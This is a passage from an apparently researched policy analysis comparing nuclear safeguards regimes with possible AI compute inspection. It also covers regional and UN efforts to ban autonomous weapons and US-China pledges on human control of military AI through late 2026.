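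Brazil's foreign ministry replied that the procedures under negotiation would give complete control over everything the plant produced, including its enrichment level. ABACC had already accepted the procedures, according to EBC's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004).

An example shows why this was a serious argument. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and declares that its product is 4% uranium-235 and its waste 0.3%. The only split that fits those figures is about 111 kg of product, containing 4.44 kg of uranium-235, and 889 kg of waste, containing 2.67 kg. If the operator had secretly removed some highly enriched uranium, either the total weight or the amount of uranium-235 would be too low. An inspector can check this by weighing and sampling the containers entering and leaving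 the plant, without seeing the centrifuges.

However, it works only for uranium that is weighed. An operator could bring in undeclared gas through a hidden pipe and take the product out through another. It was therefore important that Brazil let inspectors see the pipes and valves in October, though panels still hid other components. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) adds that the visit was partly a trial for the inspectors to determine whether the restrictions would hinder their work.

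The two sides settled late that year. Squassoni and Fite understand that Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first four cascades but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The IAEA also planned extra surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

Inspectors call this arrangement managed access. The host may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, as long as they can still answer their question another way. At Resende, inspectors needed to find out where the uranium went, and seeing the bearings would have helped little with that.

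The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* doubted Brazil's explanation that it feared leaks from the IAEA, and suggested that the panels hid the origin of the centrifuge design. It cited evidence that Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German centrifuge manufacturer, had helped the Brazilians. Even if that was right, the material balance would still show whether Brazil had diverted declared uranium. But managed access leaves other suspicions unresolved, and a government that uses it should expect them.

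### Euratom's powers over companies

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has inspected civilian nuclear plants in its member states since the late 1950s. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and deal directly with the companies that run the plants. In the South American system, a national authority stands between the operator and ABACC. Marzo said ABACC's founders had first wanted something quite similar to Euratom, and he regarded this extra level as the main difference between the two.

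Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, companies must describe their plants to the Commission, keep records and admit inspectors. If a company refuses entry, the Commission can seek a court order. It can respond to breaches by issuing a warning, putting the company under outside administration for up to four months or withdrawing its nuclear material. ABACC has no comparable power over companies. But Euratom's safeguards do not cover material that members are processing for defence, an exemption that suited France and later the United Kingdom, both of which had nuclear weapons.

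Euratom's strong powers over companies did not make it easier to work with the IAEA, which also inspects in Euratom countries. Marzo believed that 25 difficult years with Euratom had made IAEA officials reluctant to coordinate with ABACC. Squassoni and Fite also note that attempts to introduce new inspection methods at European centrifuge plants had not gone particularly smoothly.

### How Western Europe limited German weapons

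The Western European Union (WEU), a defence organisation of seven states, limited weapons themselves. In the 1950s, NATO wanted West German troops, but France feared a rearmed Germany. In 1954, West Germany promised not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, or certain conventional arms such as strategic bombers and larger warships. The other continental members accepted controls on their stocks of weapons, and the WEU's Agency for the Control of Armaments was to check compliance with both commitments.

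Each year the agency sent governments a questionnaire and compared the answers with NATO data, defence budgets and trade journals, according to UNIDIR's *From Versailles to Baghdad*. Inspectors then visited depots and factories, usually with at least five working days' notice. A British minister told Parliament that they made 22 inspections in West Germany in 1962 (Hansard, 1963). Across all seven members, they averaged 70 inspections a year between 1968 and 1973. They could question managers and read accounts, but at private factories they mostly had to rely on informed judgement. A 1957 convention would have made access easier, but France never ratified it.

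The strongest members also kept inspectors away from their own weapons. Britain had persuaded the other members to exclude its territory from the agency's remit, and it restricted access to its depots on the continent by claiming that they were NATO facilities. France refused to let the agency inspect its nuclear weapons. CVCE's *Armaments control*, a history of the agency, nevertheless credits it with restoring trust between France and West Germany. UNIDIR's account attributes the apparent success to the West Germans' desire to show that they were keeping their promises.

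The German promise also had a gap, because it covered only manufacture on German territory. In 1957, France and West Germany secretly agreed to cooperate on armaments, including in the atomic field, and the French defence minister proposed that German researchers work at French institutions. The WEU learned of the agreement afterwards. A developer facing a compute cap at home could similarly send its engineers to train a model abroad, unless the cap applied to the company as well as its home territory.

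The limits loosened over time. The WEU's council could change the list of conventional arms by a two-thirds vote if West Germany asked and NATO's supreme commander recommended it. In the 1970s, German shipyards were short of work and lost foreign orders for warships they were not allowed to build. The council dropped the naval restrictions in 1980 and the remaining conventional ones in 1984. A bloc with a compute threshold would need a similar procedure, because a fixed number of FLOP soon goes out of date. But it should expect companies to use the procedure to press for a higher number whenever they lose business because of the limit.

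### Choices for a regional AI inspectorate

ABACC borrows inspectors, which is cheap and brings in people who know the plants. Many of the people who understand large AI training runs work for a handful of competing companies, so a borrowed inspector could end up examining a rival's data centre. Permanent staff like Euratom's would be safer. It would also be useful for an AI inspectorate to have powers over companies, because they own much of the hardware.

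Under the Quadripartite Agreement, if a government considers design information particularly sensitive, the IAEA examines it on the premises and need not receive a copy. The agency may not pass what it learns to other governments. A similar rule would work well for AI. An inspector could read a developer's training records on site and leave without the model's weights.

Outside powers would be harder to satisfy. ABACC approved the Resende procedures months before the IAEA did, perhaps because it knew the plant better or because it was more lenient. The United States or China would likewise wonder whether an AI bloc's inspectors were well informed or just lenient, and no global agency exists to check the inspectors' work. The bloc could invite outside experts to take their own measurements alongside its staff.

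An AI bloc would also have to decide whether its inspections cover military data centres. The South American system covers military sites, but a government may withdraw nuclear material from ordinary inspection to fuel a submarine, though the IAEA must still be told how much. The bloc could at least require its members' armed forces to declare how many chips they have.

### What a data centre leaves to count

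Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers. If the records list 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing, and measurement error can't explain the difference. But the records start from what the owner declares, so they would omit any chips the owner didn't declare. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Around 1996, the IAEA was still checking whether Argentina and Brazil had declared everything at the outset. It was being careful because South Africa had announced, during a similar check, that it had once built nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

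Inspectors can still sample the product and waste of an enrichment run months later, but a training run leaves no comparable material to measure. The chips are unchanged, and the size of the finished model's file depends on its number of parameters, not on how long the developer trained it. The operator's own logs may therefore be the only record of how much computation the run used.

Inspectors can work out from a site's chip count the most computing it could do. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100-equivalents would need nearly eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so inspectors could largely ignore a site of that size unless its owner linked it to others. But a site with 10,000 could complete about a dozen such runs in a year or spend the year answering customers' questions, and inspectors could not tell which from the count. For a site that large, they need technical monitoring of the chips while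 they run, or records that the operator cannot alter.

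## Regional declarations on autonomous weapons and the 2026 Geneva conference

Latin America, the first inhabited region to ban nuclear weapons, also held the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica hosted the two-day conference in San José in February 2023, and the governments there issued the Belén Communiqué, a joint call for a treaty on these weapons. Caribbean states issued their own declaration that September, and West African states did so in April 2024.

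No region has banned autonomous weapons. The signatories of the regional declarations agreed to work for a global treaty, but the texts leave them free to buy and use such weapons in the meantime. Campaigners greeted the first two declarations as historic.

### What the regional texts commit states to

The table compares the three texts with a fourth, which the leaders of Latin America, Spain, Portugal and Andorra adopted at a summit a month after San José. CARICOM is the Caribbean Community, and ECOWAS is the Economic Community of West African States.

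| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | What a treaty should prohibit | What they promise to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | 24 February 2023 | 33 Latin American and Caribbean states | Some weapons, not named | Promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty |
| Ibero-American communiqué | 25 March 2023 | Leaders of the Ibero-American countries | Some weapons, not named | Promote the negotiation of a binding treaty |
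| CARICOM Declaration | 6 September 2023 | CARICOM states | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons, and weapons used against people | Work together towards negotiating a binding treaty |
| Freetown Communiqué | 18 April 2024 | Representatives of ECOWAS states | Some weapons, not named | Support urgent negotiation and seek a common regional position |

The figure of 33 states comes from *Significant act of political leadership* (2023) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty. If it is correct, every country in Latin America and the Caribbean joined, the same 33 that belong to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* gives the number as "over 30", and Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* reports that 29 attended the conference. A few governments probably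 joined without attending.

Later texts borrowed heavily from the Belén text. The Ibero-American Summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023) repeats much of Belén's language but omits the word "urgent". It also mentions that a group of states had already presented a draft protocol on autonomous weapons in Geneva, so some governments had gone beyond asking for negotiations. By September 2023, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) could also cite texts from the Organization of American States and two Central American bodies.

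Only the Caribbean governments specified which weapons they wanted to prohibit (Stop Killer Robots, *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference*, 2023). Their concerns were partly domestic, as CARICOM (2023) mentions gangs, terrorists, policing and border security alongside war. The West African governments similarly feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and that criminal networks and armed groups would acquire them, according to the communiqué from ECOWAS's *Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspect of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024).

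A global treaty would help with this only indirectly, by reducing the number of such weapons that states make and sell. A regional ban could deal with imports directly. ECOWAS states adopted a similar measure in 2006, a convention that prohibits transfers of small arms into the region unless a government obtains an exemption. Nobody appears to have proposed the same for autonomous weapons. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, where much of the region's fighting takes place, left ECOWAS in January 2025, so a new ECOWAS rule would not cover them.

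African governments had taken a continental position before the Freetown meeting. In 2021, the African Group at the UN called for a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, adopted a resolution on the same subject. South-East Asian governments have been more cautious. ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement on AI in February 2025 that dealt mainly with cooperation among themselves.

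These texts lack the features that make Tlatelolco work: an agreed definition of a prohibited weapon, ratification, and a body to which one member can complain about another. They also contain no requests or obligations for outside powers. The United States and Russia attended the San José conference as observers, but only the region's governments joined the communiqué.

The texts did have some diplomatic effect. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* credits the San José meeting with involving several Caribbean states that are not members of the Geneva forum where most of the discussion takes place. The West African governments cited both earlier declarations in their own. Three Latin American countries (Brazil, Mexico and Panama) were among the seven that proposed treaty negotiations in Geneva in 2026.

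### The two-tier approach

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. Anews reports that the ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict how states develop and use all others. Stop Killer Robots and CARICOM want much the same.

For example, a hypothetical drone that searches a town for men carrying rifles would be illegal because it targets people. A drone whose software keeps changing after launch would also be illegal, because even its makers cannot predict what it will attack. But a navy could keep an automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since it targets objects and the crew can limit when it operates.

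Regulation is necessary because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The rules could reduce that uncertainty by limiting what kinds of target the weapon may attack, and where and for how long it may operate. They would also cover autonomous weapons that do not use AI.

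Supporters disagree about how much to prohibit. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a ban on weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with international humanitarian law. This law governs conduct in war and requires armed forces, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Using a weapon that cannot comply with it is already illegal, so a treaty that banned only such weapons would make the law clearer and easier to apply but would prohibit little that armies are now allowed to do.

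A ban on targeting people would prohibit more, including attacks that would otherwise be lawful, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets in war. It would also be awkward to draft. A drone that attacks tanks kills the people inside, so negotiators would have to decide whether it targets objects or people. If they allowed attacks on any vehicle, armies could get around much of the ban, at least against troops who travel by road.

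### From expert talks to a draft text

The forum in Geneva is the CCW, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. The convention itself is mostly a framework. The rules are in protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each member chooses which protocols to accept. (These differ from the protocols to the nuclear zones, which contain promises by outside powers.)

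CCW members decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. They still agreed in 1995 to ban blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, but autonomous weapons have been much harder. Talks began in 2014, and at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate for binding rules. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, Russia did not want to commit itself in advance, while the United States preferred a non-binding text that would clarify existing law. The conference sent the subject back to a group of government experts.

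The experts later received a mandate to draft a text and finished three years of work in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had accepted a text defining these weapons, in talks the Netherlands oversaw. The draft combined prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch (2026) particularly wanted to keep the draft's paragraph 36, on human control and judgment, which provides for a "responsible chain of command" so that a person can assess whether an attack would be legal.

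This was more than the talks had achieved in the previous decade. But the experts did not decide whether their "elements for an instrument" would go into a treaty, a political declaration or something else. That probably made the elements easier to accept, because governments that oppose a treaty could agree on what one might contain without committing to it.

In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 states in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). China did not vote against it. About 25 of the UN's 193 members abstained or did not vote.

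First Committee votes are not binding, and a government that votes for negotiations may still reject any resulting treaty. But the vote did show that there were few opponents and that they would have lost under majority voting.

### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch had called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, just over three-quarters of the CCW's membership (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

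Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia was the most obstructive. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because it objected to the rules of procedure. The last session ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words.

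Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. A group of experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Any such protocol would then need consensus among the members, so a government that dislikes the draft can block it either in the expert group or when members decide whether to adopt it.

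The disputed verb may matter less than it seems. In 2019, on Russia's own initiative, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. But its mandate specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate specifies only "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a list of recommendations.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, when he leaves office. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* quotes Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, complaining that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His complaint was a little unfair, since the experts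 now have a draft to work from and a deadline. But nothing in the mandate makes Russia or the United States more likely to accept binding rules in 2028 than in 2026.

It is not obvious why the opponents fought so hard. A new protocol would bind only the members that accepted it, so Russia and the United States could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. Perhaps they expected a treaty to make their weapons harder to sell and their attacks harder to justify even if they stayed out. If so, a treaty might affect countries that never join it.

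### Treaties outside the consensus rule

Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now think states should consider a new process outside the CCW. Two well-known precedents began after CCW talks in Geneva failed. In 1996, CCW members could agree only on partial restrictions on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a full ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006, CCW members failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area). Norway then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

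Just Security points out that states working this way have completed strong treaties in 15 months or less. States could also begin at the General Assembly, as they did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly decides by vote and includes the Caribbean states outside the CCW. But its members can vote for a mandate without intending to join the treaty. Although 122 states voted to adopt the 2017 treaty, no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

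Supporters of a separate treaty argue first that it would establish a norm, an expectation about acceptable conduct that affects even governments that never signed. Their best evidence is the landmine convention. Most of the world's states joined it and destroyed millions of stockpiled mines, and open international trade in anti-personnel mines nearly stopped. The timing may also favour an early treaty on autonomous weapons, because it is easier for an army to give up a weapon before it has trained its soldiers to depend on it. Activists told AP that armed forces have used drones that can strike independently in a few conflicts, but that these drones are not yet widely deployed.

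Supporters also expect a treaty to affect manufacturers. Member states would stop buying prohibited weapons, and their banks and pension funds might stop investing in companies that make them. In 2016, Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them, even though the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The company said political opposition had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales.

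This pressure would probably work differently on the makers of autonomous weapons. A cluster bomb is a separate product, and a company that can't sell it may close the production line. A drone maker could sell customers in treaty countries software that requires a person to approve each strike, and remove that requirement for everyone else. It would keep both markets and have little reason to stop working on autonomy. The treaty countries would at least get the human approval they wanted in the drones they buy, provided that nobody removed the requirement later.

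The main argument against a separate treaty is that the biggest users would stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the landmine convention, and Russia has used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States gave Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine, as a member of the landmine convention, had promised not to acquire such mines. The norm against these weapons had discouraged trade in peacetime, but it did not stop Ukraine from accepting them when it was under attack.

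Armies also had less reason to keep mines and cluster munitions, which many generals considered old technology that other weapons could partly replace. Armed forces are still discovering what autonomous weapons can do, and these weapons may be most valuable where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. A country that expects to fight in such conditions would give up more than most governments gave up in 1997.

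A consensus agreement could cover Russia and the United States, but only on terms they accept, and those terms might allow everything they already plan to do. Waiting until 2028 would show what the Geneva talks can produce. In the meantime, governments that want a ban could use the experts' draft to prepare a separate text, so that they could begin negotiations quickly if the CCW fails again. The threat of a treaty written without them might make the ban's opponents more flexible, though they have faced it since at least 2021.

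### Withdrawals from the landmine convention

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine convention on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia (Poland and Lithuania border the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad), and all five said the Russian threat meant they needed every available means of slowing an invasion. Lithuania had also become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention, in March 2025.

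The convention allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This prevented Ukraine from leaving. In July 2025, it announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension.

It is unclear whether these withdrawals mean the ban has failed. About 160 countries remain members, including Norway, which also borders Russia. But most of the remaining members have no powerful neighbour likely to invade them, so they give up little by staying. The countries that left were among those that gave up the most under the ban. They had accepted it when they thought an invasion unlikely, and changed their minds when Russia, which was never a member, attacked Ukraine.

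The same could easily happen to a ban on autonomous weapons. None of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in Geneva seems to expect an invasion by a neighbour. Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean could probably keep a ban for decades, as they have kept the Treaty of Tlatelolco. In West Africa, the threat to a ban would more likely come from armed groups with cheap drones, since an army facing them might want the same technology. The Baltic states and Poland might never join, or join and then leave at the first serious warning.

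A longer notice period would make it harder to leave a ban quickly, but might also discourage vulnerable countries from joining. Notice also gives other countries less protection when the ban covers software than when it covers mines. A government without mines must buy or manufacture them, which takes time and may be detected. A government that already owns suitable drones could develop the targeting software during the notice period and install it the day its withdrawal takes effect, which might leave its neighbours very little time to respond.

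Another solution could draw on the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Many governments joined on condition that it would no longer bind them towards an enemy that used such weapons first. A ban on autonomous weapons could include a similar exception, so that members threatened by an outside power could respond without leaving the treaty. Poland or Finland might accept that. However, members would want to keep the weapons, or at least the software, ready, and other members would find it harder to tell preparation for self-defence from a plan to break the ban.

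## Pledges by the United States and China on human control of military AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, hours before the Geneva conference ended, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on much the same subject that week.

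The United States and China have made several pledges on human control of military AI in recent years, jointly or separately. None is legally binding, and none resembles the protocols to the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties. A bloc that banned autonomous weapons would still want to know how far it could rely on these pledges.

### The Political Declaration and the military AI summits

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States included the same words in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the final text, which it opened to other governments that November, omitted them. Consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence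 and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a paper from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the final text of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states say they will review the legality of their military AI systems, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible practices, but they don't rule out any weapon. American policy at the time already allowed autonomous weapons, subject to senior review for some types.

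A second set of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a short, general call to action. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that brought back the nuclear wording of 2022. More than 60 countries endorsed it, including four with nuclear weapons (the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan). China attended but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did.

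China stopped signing the summit texts after one summit and the United States after two, although the texts would not have bound either country. A state can stop supporting a political declaration by not signing the next one, whereas a state that leaves the landmine convention has to give six months' notice and explain its reasons.

In a 2021 paper for the CCW, China said that countries should never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and it opposed using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. Of all the pledges, this one comes closest to what a third region would want, because it concerns what a strong country may do to a weaker one. But no government admits to pursuing hegemony, and a government that starts a war can call it self-defence. The paper also doesn't name any weapons that China would keep out of such a war.

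### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Twenty months later, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

The statement's strength is that both governments published it in much the same words. It also rules out a specific act, letting a machine decide to launch. But it leaves a good deal open. Su and colleagues point out that AI may be useful in early warning and intelligence as well as in command systems. If software produced a false missile warning and a president had only a few minutes to respond, the president would still be making the decision, so the statement would be satisfied.

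The Lima statement adds little for Latin America because the United States and China have already promised in a treaty protocol not to use nuclear weapons against the region at all. The statement does reduce the risk of an accidental nuclear war between the two powers, which would harm everyone, but it does not protect the region against drones.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the official talks lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society blames the staffing. Diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without agencies that could test advanced models or had authority over them.

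### The dialogue and the incident channel

More than two years passed before the next official talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given the pace of AI development. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. China announced the agreement as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had published no matching statement by July.

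The first session of the AI dialogue took place around trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the negotiations and the dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither man is responsible for armed forces, so the dialogue is unlikely to settle how much autonomy weapons are allowed.

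This time, both governments published statements. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. The two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in or before November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

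None of this obliges either side to refrain from anything. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the November session took place.

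The incident channel may be the most useful part. AI-enabled cyber incidents could easily look like deliberate escalation, according to a text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, and a quick call might prevent retaliation for an accident. But the channel connects only Washington and Beijing, and neither published text would require anyone to warn Brazil if an American or Chinese system ran out of control in Brazilian networks.

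### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

There are three accounts of what the presidents agreed on 19 November, and they differ in substance.

Bessent was the most specific. In the CNBC interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved.

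Those are three different rules. The first covers every military decision. The second covers only major actions, and nobody has defined "major". Under the third, a general could approve an operation once and then let drones choose their own targets for weeks.

Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", which he didn't limit to military uses. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

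In the Chinese account, a Xinhua readout reported by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had said much the same at the White House in September. The Xinhua readout does not mention military AI.

VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work, and no text appears to have been released by early December. China may well accept Bessent's version, but anyone who wanted to hold Beijing to it would have to rely on an American official's account.

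### What a third region would still lack

The table sets out what each pledge covers. It leaves out the A Coruña text, since neither power endorsed it.

| Pledge | Made by | Addressed to | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | China | All states | Using military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | United States and others, without China | All states | No particular weapon or attack |
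| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | United States and others, without China | All states | Nuclear decisions without human control |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States and China | Each other | A machine's decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | United States and China | Each other | Nothing |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | United States and China | Each other | A "major" operation launched without a human |

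None of the six is legally binding, and none includes a way to check compliance. Two rivals can partly make up for this, because each spies on the other and can threaten to drop its own restraint if the other cheats. Latin American and West African governments have much weaker intelligence services and no comparable restraint to withdraw.

They also have no standing, so Washington and Beijing could reinterpret the Shenzhen understanding, or give it up for a trade concession, without consulting anyone.

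A further problem is that pledges of human control rule out less than the nuclear powers' promise not to use nuclear weapons in Latin America. A country can keep a pledge of human control and still attack with any weapon, provided that a person takes part in the decision, and that person might spend an hour on a target or approve a hundred in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must remain in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

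### Cleobury's negative AI assurances

Simon Cleobury, an arms-control specialist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, thought a comprehensive treaty was unlikely soon because the major military powers do not want limits on the weapons they can develop. In *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), a paper for the Singapore school RSIS, he suggested giving pledges on human control more weight by starting with national declarations, which he called negative AI assurances.

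The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each declare that they will never use AI in the command, control and communications of their nuclear weapons. The Council would endorse these declarations in a resolution and call on the other nuclear-armed states to do the same. It would also call on all states to declare that they will never use AI in decisions to use force and will always keep humans responsible for those decisions. If the Council could not pass a resolution, the leaders of the five could issue a joint statement, as they did on preventing nuclear war in January 2022.

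Cleobury's model is the Security Council's treatment of nuclear assurances. In resolution 984, in 1995, the Council welcomed promises by its five permanent members not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. Cleobury thinks an AI version would provide "some level of legally binding commitment", but admits that states can ignore resolutions and that a call to act is weaker than a signed agreement. He may still be overstating the legal effect, because the Council only took note of the five statements, and a similar resolution on AI would leave the legal position much as it was. The Council could impose obligations by using stronger language, but any permanent member could veto the resolution.

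The first declaration would also go further than the Lima statement, because it would keep AI out of communications and warning systems altogether. Armed forces may find AI most useful in those systems, so they would give up a lot by agreeing. A narrower promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons has better prospects. The United States, Britain and France made one in 2022, and China joined the United States in making one in Lima. Russia is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that has not done so.

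The part of the plan about the use of force matters most to a regional bloc, but it is also the weakest, since the Council would only call on states to make the promise. Resolution 984, which concerned promises to a defined group of countries that had themselves given up nuclear weapons, offers a way to improve it. A bloc that had banned autonomous weapons could ask for a similar assurance that names its members and the weapons that nobody will use against them.

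### Channels, habits and cheap promises

Defenders of these pledges argue that officials who meet regularly learn whom to call, and that agreed wording gives later negotiators something to build on. They do not usually claim that the pledges restrain anyone directly. The history of the 2022 nuclear wording partly supports them. It was dropped from the Political Declaration but returned in Seoul, and China later affirmed a shorter version jointly with the United States.

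The two militaries' regular talks on avoiding accidents are another example. Officers from both sides met in Shanghai while the presidents were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how well each side had followed a set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). AI has no equivalent yet. The military talks have also stopped during the kind of crisis they exist for. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

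Sceptics reply that the pledges are not evidence of either country's intentions, because a government that meant to break them would have had no reason to avoid making them. Neither power has had to make a concession such as cancelling a weapon or admitting inspectors. Bessent said the Shenzhen understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy, and the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) also reports that in September the US secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Bessent's wording would allow such a command as long as a human launched each major operation.

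The case for habits is reasonable for relations between Washington and Beijing, but much weaker for a third region, which takes part in none of the meetings. A bloc could still make some use of the pledges by asking each power to repeat to it in writing what that power has reportedly told the other. If the United States and China really agree that no major operation should begin without a human decision, they would give up little by promising this to Latin America. A refusal would suggest that they want to keep the option of beginning one without a human decision.

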